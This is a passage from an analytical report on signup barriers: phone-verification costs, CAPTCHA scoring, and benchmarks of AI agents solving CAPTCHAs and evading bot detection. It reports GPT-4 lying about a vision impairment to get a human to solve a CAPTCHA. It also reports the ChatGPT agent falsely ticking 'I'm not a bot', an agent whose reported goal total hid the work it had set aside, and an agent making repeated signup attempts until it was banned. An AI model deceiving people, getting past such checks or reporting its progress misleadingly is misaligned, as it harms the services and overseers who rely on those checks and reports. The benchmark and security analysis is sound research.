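| Limits on network addresses | $17 | 7.5% |
| Phone code, at $0.20 each | $200 | 88.6% |
| Total | about $226 | |

The phone code accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the cost. Without it, a thousand attempts would cost about $26. The total is within the range of $85 to $500 that merchants charged for finished accounts, which suggests the model is roughly right. The cheapest merchants probably saved money by reusing phone numbers, since fewer than 30% of the numbers in the study were unique.

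These figures assume that every attempt succeeds. If the abuser needs accounts that last a month, and Google disables 68% of them before then, the success rate s is 0.32 and a thousand usable accounts cost about $705. Catching accounts after signup can raise the cost as much as adding another check. If the cost per attempt stays the same, cutting the success rate from 90% to 21% more than quadruples the cost of each usable account.

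But a low success rate does little to stop abusers when attempts are almost free. This would explain why merchants selling Twitter accounts could fail 92% of their CAPTCHAs and still charge only four cents per account. The formula also overstates the cost when an attempt fails early, because an abuser who fails the CAPTCHA hasn't yet paid for a phone code.

At the Cambridge average price for a US phone code, and with other prices at their 2014 levels, a thousand signup attempts would have cost about $286 in 2025, with phone codes making up 91% of the total. The total would have been $126 with British numbers and almost $5,000 with Japanese numbers. If the buyer also paid for failed attempts, a thousand US accounts would have cost about $317 at a 90% success rate and about $1,360 at 21%. These figures are rough because the Cambridge average covers many platforms and the researchers measured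 the success rates only for Facebook.

Whether these costs deter people depends on what they want the accounts for. At a revenue of $0.00001 per message, a spammer whose account cost 23 cents would have to send about 23,000 messages to break even, compared with a hundred if the only cost were a CAPTCHA. But 23 cents would hardly matter to someone who uses an account to defraud one person of $500, and price does little to stop an agent whose task needs only one account. The sailor's agent might avoid even that cost by using her own mailbox and phone.

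### Honest people pay too

A phone check costs nothing extra for people who already have a suitable number. Others may have to buy a SIM card, borrow a phone or do without the account. A price that hardly matters to a profitable spammer may be an obstacle to someone on a low income. High SIM prices probably discourage fake accounts, as the Cambridge researchers argue, but honest users pay them too. Abusers can often buy numbers in whichever country is cheapest, while ordinary users have to get one where they live.

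Some people are also excluded because they have the wrong kind of phone number. In a Hacker News thread about the Cambridge study, the commenter lrvick, who had neither a smartphone nor a mobile carrier, wrote that most sites treated his internet phone number as fake. He said he often had to buy verifications from the "shady" sellers to open his own accounts. In a study of free disposable numbers, Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) note that people use them to protect their privacy as well as for fraud. So the market the Cambridge index tracks probably serves some honest customers, though nobody seems to know how many.

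The service also pays to send the texts. A Center for Global Development survey of bulk messaging prices found that reaching the median user whose phone had no internet connection cost $5.33 per hundred messages. At that price, a free service would spend more than five cents on every signup, even for people who never came back, and might reasonably decide not to offer accounts in countries where texts are expensive.

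Defenders of phone checks reply that a service doesn't have to ask everyone for a code. Motoyama and colleagues argued for starting with the cheap CAPTCHA and adding more expensive checks only once an abuser would begin to profit. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, asking for a phone code only after certain triggers, such as several signups from one network address. The researchers had anecdotal evidence that this worked, since Gmail accounts that once sold for $8 per thousand had become hard to find at any price. Thomas and colleagues likewise recommended phone checks for accounts that looked suspicious but not suspicious enough to disable, so most honest newcomers would never see the check.

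This spares most people, but a service can still wrongly suspect others. DMA's *Mobile phone Verification* (2014), from a marketing trade body, describes a company that scored phone numbers so its customers could block risky signups or ask for more evidence. The article raises the possibility that this is "weblining", the online equivalent of redlining, in which banks refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods.

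The Google data suggest that the worry is justified. At seven of the eight carriers whose numbers abusers used most, 91% to 99% of the users verifying accounts were honest, and at the eighth, 41% were. Most of the seven were Indian or Indonesian. Google nevertheless restricted some Indian and Indonesian carriers to one account per number, which could shut out some members of a family that shares a phone.

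## 2014 to 2026: scoring the visitor, and testing AI agents against CAPTCHAs

### From distorted words to a background check

A service that asks only suspicious newcomers for a phone code first has to decide who looks suspicious. Google built that decision into reCAPTCHA, partly because programs had learned to read the distorted words. Distorting the words further would mostly have kept out people. When Google announced a new version in December 2014, it said current software could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

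The new version showed a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Clicking it proved very little by itself, so Google's software also examined the browser and how the visitor behaved around the time of the click. It let visitors who seemed ordinary straight through and gave everyone else a puzzle, such as picking out every square of a photograph that contained a traffic light. According to *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) in the Japanese trade publication @IT, picture puzzles became the mainstream kind of CAPTCHA in the 2010s, but deep learning later made programs good at those too.

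In 2018 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v3, which has no box to click. It runs in the background and gives the site a score for the visitor, from 0 (very likely a program) to 1 (very likely a person).

Scoring visitors avoids two weaknesses of puzzles: they drive customers away, as Manber had feared at Yahoo, and they have right answers. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, argues that developers will eventually automate any task with a right answer, according to @IT. A score has no right answer for a program to learn, although the program may still come to resemble an ordinary visitor.

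### How a site uses a score

According to Cloudflare, a website can check that a request is valid, but usually can't tell whether it came from a person at a screen or an independent program. A score therefore has to rely on indirect signs. @IT lists the visitor's cookies, how often the visitor sends requests, how they use the page, the technical traits of the encrypted connection, and the browser's fingerprint, a combination of details such as version and screen size that distinguishes it from most other browsers.

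Each sign is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Suppose one signup in ten is automated, and a sign appears in 60% of automated signups and 10% of human ones. The odds that a signup is automated start at 1 to 9. The sign is six times as common in automated signups, so finding it raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A second sign of the same strength raises them to 36 to 9, or 80%. These numbers are illustrative, and vendors keep their actual formulas secret.

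The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent among people, but often they aren't. Someone using a privacy-minded browser may have no cookies, an unusual fingerprint and a shared network address, all for the same harmless reason. Software that counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the probability that this person was a program.

The site decides what to do with the score. It might immediately open an account for a new visitor who scores above 0.7, ask for an email or phone code between 0.3 and 0.7, and hold anything lower for a person to review. A stricter threshold stops more programs but also more people. Google suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5, which sites can adjust after seeing their own traffic.

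The share of flagged signups that come from people depends heavily on how common programs are. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of programs and wrongly flags 2% of people. If 100 of 1,000 signups are automated, it flags 80 programs and 18 people. If only ten are automated, it flags eight programs and about twenty people. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, put bots at about 56% of internet traffic, but that includes search crawlers and other programs that never open an account, so it doesn't show how common programs are on a particular signup page.

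### Turnstile and device attestation

Cloudflare offers a similar check, Turnstile, which any site can add to a form. It runs small tests in the visitor's browser and shows at most a box to tick. The site receives a pass or fail result, whereas reCAPTCHA v3 gives it a score to interpret. Cloudflare's *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) reports that the company serves 7.6 billion challenges a day, counting both Turnstile and its full-page checks.

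Device attestation checks the visitor's hardware. Many phones and laptops contain a chip with a secret key that lets the manufacturer recognise a genuine device. When a site requests proof, the device identifies itself to the manufacturer, the manufacturer vouches for it, and the browser gives the site a signed token. Apple introduced such tokens in 2022, and Cloudflare accepts them. The cryptography prevents the manufacturer from learning which site the visitor wants to use, and the site learns only that the request comes from a genuine device.

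A token of this kind doesn't show who is using the device. The sailor's agent could in principle benefit from one if it runs on her laptop while she makes dinner, but probably not if it runs on a rented server, even though she is equally responsible for it in both cases.

### The privacy objection

Scoring requires information about the visitor, whereas a puzzle requires only an answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *COGNITION* that more than 10 million commercial websites have a CAPTCHA. A company whose software runs on a large share of them could, in principle, track people from site to site. reCAPTCHA v3 also collects this information from visitors who never see a test and may not know there is one. Visitors who protect their privacy, for instance by deleting their cookies, give the software less evidence that they are human.

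Google replies that it does not use reCAPTCHA data for personalised advertising, and Cloudflare has made a similar promise about Turnstile. Visitors have no practical way to check either promise, and neither promise helps people who get a poor score because they guard their privacy.

Cloudflare's more substantial reply is a plan to collect less data. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (Thubron, 2026) describes Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that has good reason to think a visitor is a person would issue her anonymous tokens. Her browser could present them to other sites as evidence that a person is involved or that an agent is acting for one, without revealing her identity or browsing history.

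The proposal says the system shouldn't exclude particular devices or browsers. But as Thubron points out, nobody has yet settled what counts as good reason to believe a visitor is a person, and the criteria could still make some browsers less likely to receive tokens. The system also needs someone to vouch for each visitor, so people with little history on any large site may still have to solve puzzles.

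### People and programs before agents

By 2023 programs had an advantage over people on several kinds of puzzle that sites still used. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Andrew Searles and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, and elsewhere, measured how people did on current CAPTCHAs and took the rates for programs from earlier papers. MEXC News summed up the result in *They Don’t Work, Here’s What Does* by saying that programs had become better than people. The comparison shows that specialised programs could beat a typical visitor, but the people and programs weren't tested on the same puzzles under the same conditions.

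In the same year, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In an exchange that became famous, the model messaged a worker on an online marketplace for odd jobs and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

By the center's own account, a researcher suggested the marketplace to GPT-4 and operated the browser for it, because the model couldn't use web pages itself. The excuse was the model's idea. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model could invent a plausible lie to get past a check, but weak evidence that it could have managed a signup alone. With this lie, the model also exploited the awkward position of blind visitors, who do sometimes have to ask strangers for this kind of help.

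In 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich published *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, about the version of reCAPTCHA that shows pictures of traffic lights and crossings. IT Brew (2025) mentions it among several signs that AI could now solve picture puzzles, and MEXC News gives the success rate as 100%. That is the rate for passing the whole check, which can take several puzzles in a row. Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of puzzles people had to solve and the number their program had to solve. They also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history.

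Somebody had to build or train each of these programs for a particular kind of puzzle, so websites could still hope to stay ahead by changing the puzzle, as von Ahn and colleagues had proposed in 2003. A general-purpose AI agent threatens that defense because it can read the instructions for a puzzle it has never seen.

### Agents meet the puzzles

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad test of this kind, and it seemed reassuring. Agents had to use a real browser to solve 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as counting objects, clicking icons in order and dragging a piece into place. The benchmark left out distorted words and simple picture grids because ordinary recognition software could already solve them.

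People passed 93.3% of the time. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0% of the time. Agents with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 25.0%, and one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 20.0%. More expensive models didn't reliably do better. OpenAI's older o1 was the most expensive in the test, at $94.60, and scored 5.0%.

Each agent went through every type of puzzle once. If that means one puzzle per type, a score of 40% is eight puzzles out of twenty, and a single lucky click adds five percentage points. The differences between the agents are therefore much less certain than the gap between all the agents and people.

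Luo and colleagues also asked people and models to count the steps each puzzle needed. In one case, a person counted three steps for clicking a few icons in order. For a similar puzzle, o3 counted five, because it listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. The researchers took this as a sign that models overthink tasks people do by habit.

Other findings were less reassuring about the puzzles on real websites. In work that Teoh and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, a general-purpose agent achieved high success rates on widely used kinds of CAPTCHA, according to Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types, adapted from the same collection as Open CaptchaWorld. The models could reliably solve puzzles that mainly required recognition, at about the cost and speed of a person. They still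 struggled to mark an exact spot, count objects in a crowded picture or keep several objects in order.

The models in that study received pictures and returned answers, but did not operate a web page. Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy on the pictures still limits what an agent could do, because good mouse control doesn't help if the model picks the wrong spot. They then used the weaknesses they had found to redesign one puzzle that asked visitors to select an animal. The best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%.

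Redesigns of this kind may not last. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed the animal puzzle every time. Models passed 80% to 90% of the time on Bingo, a harder puzzle in which the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a line on a grid. Less than a year earlier, the best agent had failed most of the puzzles in the collection.

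Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new families of puzzles, most of which a computer can generate in unlimited numbers. Some reveal the necessary information only over time, and others depend on shadows, depth or careful dragging. People solved nearly all of them, while the strongest agents passed fewer than one in ten on the first try. Giving the agents more time to think rarely helped. In one failure, an agent that was supposed to drag a jigsaw piece pressed the submit button without trying to move it.

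The scores are low partly because the researchers tested candidate puzzles on models and kept the ones the models did poorly on. This is a sensible way to build a defense, but it guarantees low scores for models like those used in the selection and is little evidence of how the next generation will score. CAPTCHAs depend on problems that machines can't yet solve, and designers may now have to find new ones every few months.

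### HLL: the answer and the way an agent reached it

In June 2026 Song and colleagues published results for eight models on *HLL*. In each test, an agent looks at a simulated web page, clicks or drags, sees what changed and continues until it submits an answer. The ten types of puzzle include reading distorted text, clicking icons in order, sliding a piece into a gap and putting swapped tiles back in place.

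The researchers used four settings. In the clean setting, the page contained only the puzzle. In the cluttered setting, irrelevant or misleading content surrounded it. The hard setting, used for five families, had smaller margins for error or more similar choices. In the fourth setting, used for eight families, an answer counted only if the agent's recorded actions also passed a trace check. The check might require that a slider had actually moved across the page, or that every swap of tiles was a legal move. It also rejected suspiciously regular clicks and agents that kept repeating the same mistake.

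| Model | Clean, 10 families | Cluttered, 10 families | Hard, 5 families | 8 families without trace check | Same 8 with trace check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
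| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 was close to perfect in most CAPTCHA families. Its weak points were clicking icons in order (55.5%) and rearranging a small board (63.0%). Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, was the easiest family. Four models read it correctly every time, and all eight averaged 84.8% on it, compared with 21.0% on clicking icons in order.

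Clutter lowered Opus's average by about eleven points and made no real difference to GPT-5.4's. Harder puzzles lowered scores more. On the five puzzle families that had a hard version, Opus's average fell from 97.8% in the clean setting to 62.0% in the hard one, and Gemini's fell from 73.7% to 24.0%.

Opus had been the best model by a wide margin, but with the trace check its score on the eight families fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, behind GPT-5.4 and well behind Gemini. On restoring swapped tiles, it fell from 96.5% to zero. Song and colleagues conclude that producing a believable sequence of actions is a separate ability from finding the answer. Some of these failures may also come from the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and drags, and the benchmark can't easily separate those from the model's own failures.

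Individual results are noisy. GPT-5.4 restored tiles successfully 36.5% of the time without the trace check and 50.3% with it, even though an extra requirement can't make a puzzle easier. The averages are more reliable, and a fall of 64 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

Song and colleagues report no results for people, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. A trace check is useful only if honest visitors pass it, and some of them have shaky hands, use a keyboard instead of a mouse or rely on software that moves the pointer for them. *HLL* also doesn't reproduce everything a live site would examine, such as the browser's fingerprint or network address, and it gives agents more time than a live site would, up to twenty minutes for each puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a separate test on reCAPTCHA v2, reports success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet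 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was much lower for GPT-5, which reasoned for so long that its puzzles kept expiring.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since those tested in *HLL*, but no benchmark scores for the newer models seem to be public. The rapid improvement on older puzzles is a reason to expect higher scores on clean pages. Results on the trace checks are harder to predict, since the model that was best at the puzzles did not come first there.

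### Five tries

A success rate of 23.8% sounds like a fairly good defense until the agent gets another try. Wang and colleagues model repeated tries as independent events with the same probability of success, p. An agent fails k tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus with the trace check, p is 0.238. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.762⁵, or about 0.26, so the agent gets through within five tries about 74% of the time. Gemini, at 45.0% a try, would get through about 95% of the time.

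If a site made its puzzle twice as hard, so that Opus passed only 11.9% of single tries, Opus would still succeed 47% of the time when given five tries. If the site kept the old puzzle but allowed only two tries, Opus would succeed 42% of the time. Limiting tries is slightly more effective here, and it doesn't require a new puzzle.

These figures depend on three assumptions: that each *HLL* puzzle counts as one try, though the benchmark may allow more than one attempt at a puzzle; that the success rate would be the same on a live site; and that every try brings a fresh puzzle from a randomly chosen family. If a site instead kept each visitor to one family, Opus's average chance of passing within five tries would be 61%, based on its rates for the separate families. It would almost always get past the board puzzle, which it passes on 60.3% of single tries, and would never restore the tiles.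 An agent that repeats its mistakes on similar puzzles would do worse still.

Limiting the number of tries causes most people little trouble. People scored 93.3% on Open CaptchaWorld, so only about one person in 220 would fail twice in a row if the tries were independent. But independence is a poor assumption for people too. A visitor who fails because she can't see the picture will fail again, and a strict limit locks her out sooner.

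A limit's effect also depends on how the site counts tries. If it counts by browser session, a visitor can reset the count by starting a new session. If it counts by network address, people who share an address, such as students in a dormitory, use up each other's tries. A limit works best against someone who opens accounts in bulk when each new set of tries costs money, for example because it requires another phone number.

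The companies that sell CAPTCHAs increasingly defend them as a way to raise the cost of attacks. hCaptcha (2026) concedes that AI has become better at its puzzles over the past decade but says they still make attacks slower and more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the original premise economic rather than cryptographic, which fits Yahoo's motives better than it fits the definitions of 2003. Liu and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They want programs to almost never pass, because a single success may be enough to reach sensitive data. The right standard depends on the site. A free mail provider can tolerate a few extra accounts because it can close them later, but one malicious upload to a package registry can do damage within hours.

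### Recognising an agent without a puzzle

Many agents never reach a puzzle. In a 2025 case described by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was filling in a form when it came to Cloudflare's checkbox. It ticked the box, explained that "This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot", and continued. The user had presumably asked for the work, but the agent still gave a false answer to the only question the check displayed. This single case doesn't show how often agents pass such checks.

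Roundtable, which sells a detection product named Proof of Human, has tried to measure how often background checks detect automation. Its founders, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, built five web tasks, including a signup form, for *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*. They ran fixed scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents in equal numbers, and tested each of five detection systems on 150 visits.

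The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the visits. Roundtable's own product came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, while Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro came last. According to Roundtable, the last two rely mainly on device and network data, while the others also examine behaviour, such as unnaturally even typing. An agent in an ordinary browser has ordinary device data, so behaviour may be the better clue, though collecting it is more intrusive.

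These overall rates are less informative about agents than they seem. A check that caught every fixed script and nothing else would score 33%, because scripts made up a third of the visits. Roundtable also didn't test any people, so a system could have scored well by flagging every visitor. The hCaptcha result is partly due to the many agents that refused to attempt a puzzle, which counted as a detection. Most of those that tried succeeded easily. Whether an agent refuses depends on the company that trained the model, so a site can't rely on it.

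The benchmark gives no separate rates for AI agents. It describes only one case, in which ChatGPT agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 while filling in the signup form, but Roundtable's own product flagged it. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* claims more broadly that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents in real browsers, and gives OpenAI's Operator as the example. So reCAPTCHA v3's risk score may still have missed many of the agents, even though it did fairly well overall.

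Separate rates would also have had a wide margin of error. With 50 AI agent visits per system, a system that caught 40 could plausibly have a true rate from 67% to 89%. Roundtable also competes with the products it tested, and it chose the tasks, the agents and the settings. It acknowledges that other researchers can't easily repeat the test, so nobody has independently confirmed its product's first-place ranking.

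These results are compatible with *HLL*, where even the best agent failed more than half of the puzzles with trace checks. *HLL* measures whether an agent can complete a puzzle it has been given, while Roundtable's benchmark measures whether a live check flags the agent as suspicious. If the check doesn't flag the agent, it may never show a puzzle.

A site that combines the two stages admits an agent if the score doesn't flag it, or if the score flags it and it then solves the puzzle. If the score flags a share d of an agent's visits, and the agent solves the puzzle with probability s, its overall chance of getting in is

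(1 − d) + d × s.

Suppose the puzzle is as hard for the agent as *HLL*'s trace-checked puzzles were for Opus, so that s is 0.238. If the score flags 30% of the agent's visits, the agent gets in 77% of the time, nearly always without seeing a puzzle. If a better score flags 80%, the agent gets in 39% of the time. Allowing five tries at the puzzle raises that to 79% and removes most of the benefit of the better score.

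A site that scored visitors better would still block the sailor's agent along with the spammer's. @IT reports that Browserbase proposes that sites check whether they can trust a visitor rather than whether the visitor is human, and that agents identify themselves with signed requests.

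## 2025 to early 2026: coding agents reach the signup page

A coding agent that has finished a program meets several signup barriers in a row. Getting past one doesn't help with the next, and any of them can stop the agent from publishing the program.

### From finished code to a public page

Suppose the sailor has none of the accounts her tide program needs, and her agent tries to open them all, starting with the code host. Anon, a company that sells software for opening websites to agents, graded 20 signup pages in *The first 30 seconds of agent onboarding*. On GitHub's page, an agent faces a visual puzzle and has to enter a code sent by email, so it needs a mailbox it can read.

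PyPI also requires a confirmed email address, followed by a second factor. The second factor comes from an app or USB key that normally belongs to a person, and an agent has neither unless somebody sets one up for it.

*Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque of the hosting company Cloudflare, lists what used to stop an agent there: a browser login, a dashboard to click through, an API token to copy and paste, and a request for a second factor. Agents already knew how to use Cloudflare's command-line tool because it has so much public documentation. But if nobody had connected the tool to an account, the agent got stuck at the login.

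If the program stores old tide readings, it also needs a database. Anon found that Supabase, a database company, requires only an email address, a password and a click on an emailed link. Signing up for MongoDB's hosted database is also easy, but the agent must then create an organisation, a project and a group of servers before it can get a key.

A web address of her own, such as one with the harbour's name in it, costs money, so the agent needs a payment card. The bank may ask the cardholder, who is at dinner, to approve the purchase. If the sailor wanted to charge for her forecasts, the agent would also need an account with a payment company. Stripe gives a new user test keys immediately but requires a phone check and business details before it handles real money.

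Some of these obstacles are unintentional. Anon reports that more than 60% of the companies it examined send a nearly empty signup page, which fills in only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. This stops simple agents, but not ones that use a full browser. A verification code sent to a person's phone stops even a very capable agent if the agent has no way to receive it.

### With a person nearby, and without one

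Chatterjee and colleagues call these steps "annoying" for an agent that works beside a developer and "a hard stop" for one that runs in the background. They have a product to promote, but Field Notes Studio, an operator with a different interest, describes the same problem in *The Signup Wall*. The company, which says AI agents run it entirely, estimates that a signup takes a person about two minutes, but its agents couldn't complete one with the tools they had.

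When an agent needs a person's help, the delay depends on how soon somebody answers. One agent waited about a minute for its owner to solve a puzzle. *168 Cycles Blocked* describes an agent that ran for about 33 days without anybody supplying any of the credentials it was waiting for.

Waiting adds up when an agent discovers the barriers one at a time. Suppose the sailor checks her messages once an hour, and her agent reaches six barriers at random moments. The agent waits half an hour on average at each barrier, or three hours in all, although clearing all six takes her about twelve minutes.

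### What an agent can do at a barrier

An agent can stop and ask a person for help. *My AI Agent Can't Sign Up for GitHub*, a post credited to Kuro, the agent itself, describes one such case, the one-minute wait. Kuro filled in GitHub's form, reached a ten-round puzzle, and asked its owner, Alex, to solve it. GitHub got the evidence it wanted that a person was present. But Alex may never have looked at the terms, because only the puzzle was left for him to do.

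If the sailor has already given her agent a token, it doesn't need the signup page. She has to spend time opening the account, and an agent that misunderstands its task could do anything the token allows. Limiting the token to one project keeps that risk small, but not every service offers such tokens. According to *168 Cycles Blocked*, the newsletter service Substack has no official way for programs to publish, so the agent needed its owner's logged-in session, which would let it do nearly everything the owner could. The service gets an account that a person opened, but it can't easily tell the sailor's actions from her agent's.

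An agent can also use a site where it doesn't need a new account. The agent in *168 Cycles Blocked* published its articles on GitHub Pages, GitHub's free web hosting, because it already had access there. Three articles and six chapters of a memoir never reached the sites it had written them for. The agent also prioritized goals that needed no credentials, and all 27 goals it completed were of this kind. An owner who saw only that total could easily miss that the agent had set aside the harder part of the job.

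A service with a strict signup page can lose customers. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an agent that gets stuck "may choose to deploy elsewhere". The sailor may then find that her agent put her page on another host because it was easy to sign up there. A host with few checks gains customers like her, but it also attracts spammers whom other hosts have turned away.

Finally, the agent can try to register anyway. In *My AI Agent Can't Sign Up for Hacker News*, Kuro reports three failed attempts to join the programmers' discussion site, the last ending in a ban. Field Notes Studio's agents failed at puzzles on GitHub, GitLab and the web host Neocities. The code host Codeberg rejected their email address because its domain was on a list of disposable email domains.

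The user pays for these failures. Field Notes Studio says that its agents at first spent money on repeated attempts, and that it now allows a couple of tries before a person takes over. Even when an agent opens an account, it may not be able to keep using it. Kuro posted twice on X through an automated browser before X flagged the account. A failed attempt does the service little harm, but a successful one may leave it with an account whose supposed owner doesn't know it exists.

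### Grades and first-hand accounts

Anon graded each of the 20 signup pages from 1 to 5 on five criteria and added up the grades. It classed three services as ready for agents, nine as possible, six as hostile and two as blocked. The table shows six services, and a higher grade means an easier signup for an agent.

| Service | Reaching the form | Few steps | CAPTCHA | Confirmation | Getting an API key | Total |
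|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 23 |
| Vercel | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| Stripe | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| GitHub | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Cloudflare | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Twilio | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

These are grades against a checklist, and they don't show how often an agent completes a signup. Adding them also hides the fact that an agent has to pass every stage. An agent that passes four stages 90% of the time and a fifth 10% of the time averages 74%, but it completes only about 7% of its signups. Twilio's API key, for example, is easy to find, but that doesn't help an agent that can't pass the mandatory phone check.

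Vercel, a hosting company, has a misleadingly high total for a different reason. It scored well because a user can join with one click through an existing account at GitHub or another code host. An agent without such an account has to create one first, and much of the difficulty is in signing up for GitHub, which scored 14.

Anon also ran an automated check of 1,993 company domains and found CAPTCHAs on 224 (11%). CAPTCHAs were more common among the 20 popular services, at least six of which used one. A coding agent's chance of meeting a CAPTCHA is therefore higher than 11%.

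The company has an interest in making signup pages look like a problem, and it advises services to drop CAPTCHAs. It claims that email confirmation and limits on repeated signups stop spam accounts just as well, but gives no evidence. Email confirmation can't be stopping many of them, since researchers who studied the account trade found mailboxes on sale for less than a cent each.

The first-hand accounts are also weak evidence for other reasons. Several are credited to agents, or to companies that say agents run them, and nobody seems to have checked the details. Owners have less to write about when an agent signs up without trouble, so failures may be overrepresented. Those failures may come from the agent's browser software as much as from the model. *168 Cycles Blocked* counts nine of the agent's 41 goals as blocked by missing credentials, but at least two of the nine needed passwords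 to the owner's own systems, which is unrelated to signup barriers.

Heinemeier Hansson (2026) describes a clear counterexample in *Clankers with claws*. He asked an agent to join Fizzy, a planning tool made by his company, 37signals. The agent had no email address, so it stopped and asked what to do. He told it to open an account with the company's email service, which it did on the first try. It then joined Fizzy and later Basecamp, another 37signals product, without help.

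Heinemeier Hansson co-owns the company behind all three services and had invited the agent to two of them, so this was a friendly test. It shows that some ordinary signup pages no longer stop an agent, though the other reports suggest that GitHub's and Hacker News's often still did. He also named each service he wanted the agent to join, which makes these signups much easier to justify than ones an agent decides on alone.

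### Opening the accounts in advance

Several of these reports conclude that a person should open the accounts before the agent starts work. Field Notes Studio recommends spending an afternoon on it. *168 Cycles Blocked* says an agent should treat credentials as "pre-conditions, not tasks", meaning it should take them as given and never try to obtain them.

The main argument is that a person can open six accounts in one sitting, whereas an agent that finds the barriers itself may have to wait at each one. A missing account can also block more than one task. In *168 Cycles Blocked*, the agent had no key for a publishing site, and one signup would have let it both post its articles there and talk to the site's other users.

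Kuro argues that services have good reasons to keep out automated signups, which spammers use, and that an agent trying to look human is competing with systems designed to catch it. Kuro therefore recommends handing signups to a person immediately, although it tried to sign up for Hacker News three times before doing so.

This approach works best when the owner knows what the agent will need. The sailor can foresee that it will need a host, but perhaps not a database. If she opens accounts for every possibility, she will have unused accounts and live tokens that somebody could steal. Field Notes Studio suggests keeping tokens in encrypted storage and giving each one only to the agents that need it.

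A service also learns less from a signup when a person opens the account in advance for agents. Field Notes Studio describes a person who opens the account, hands it to the agents and has no further involvement. She was present at signup and may even have read the terms, but she won't be there when the agents do something wrong with the account, so whether she still reads its email matters more to the service than whether she solved the CAPTCHA.

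### Rules from model developers

Model developers have their own rules about when an agent should stop. In early 2025, OpenAI said the model behind Operator, its browser agent, asked for the user's confirmation before it entered login details or responded to a CAPTCHA. The *Operator System Card* also describes refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation before critical actions, and monitoring.

OpenAI's current guide tells developers who build agents on its models to get the user's approval before an agent buys something, sends data, makes a destructive change or does anything else that would be difficult to undo. OpenAI treats entering sensitive details in a form as sending data, which would seem to cover a signup form that asks for the sailor's phone number. The guide leaves the exact approval requirements to separate guidance.

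It also tells developers to treat text on a web page as untrusted, because such text can't grant permission or override the user's instructions. Under this rule, the sailor herself has to give her agent permission to open an account, even if the host prints "agents welcome" on its signup page.

Google's *Computer use* describes a safety check on individual actions, which may class a proposed click or keystroke as allowed, as requiring the user's confirmation, or as blocked. The developer's software has to ask the user if confirmation is required and stop if the action is blocked. CurateClick's *2025 Complete Guide*, a third-party summary, lists sample rules for Google's 2025 model that prohibit automatically accepting terms of service or solving CAPTCHAs. The guide puts these rules under user confirmation, so the agent could presumably continue once the user agreed.

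Both companies leave much of the enforcement to whoever builds the agent. Google lets developers adjust its built-in policies and, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer*, advises them to write their own safety instructions. Two agents that use the same model may therefore behave differently at the same signup page.

A rule that requires confirmation also works only if somebody is available to confirm. If an agent runs overnight, its developer can make it wait until morning, which makes it much less useful, or let it approve its own requests, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

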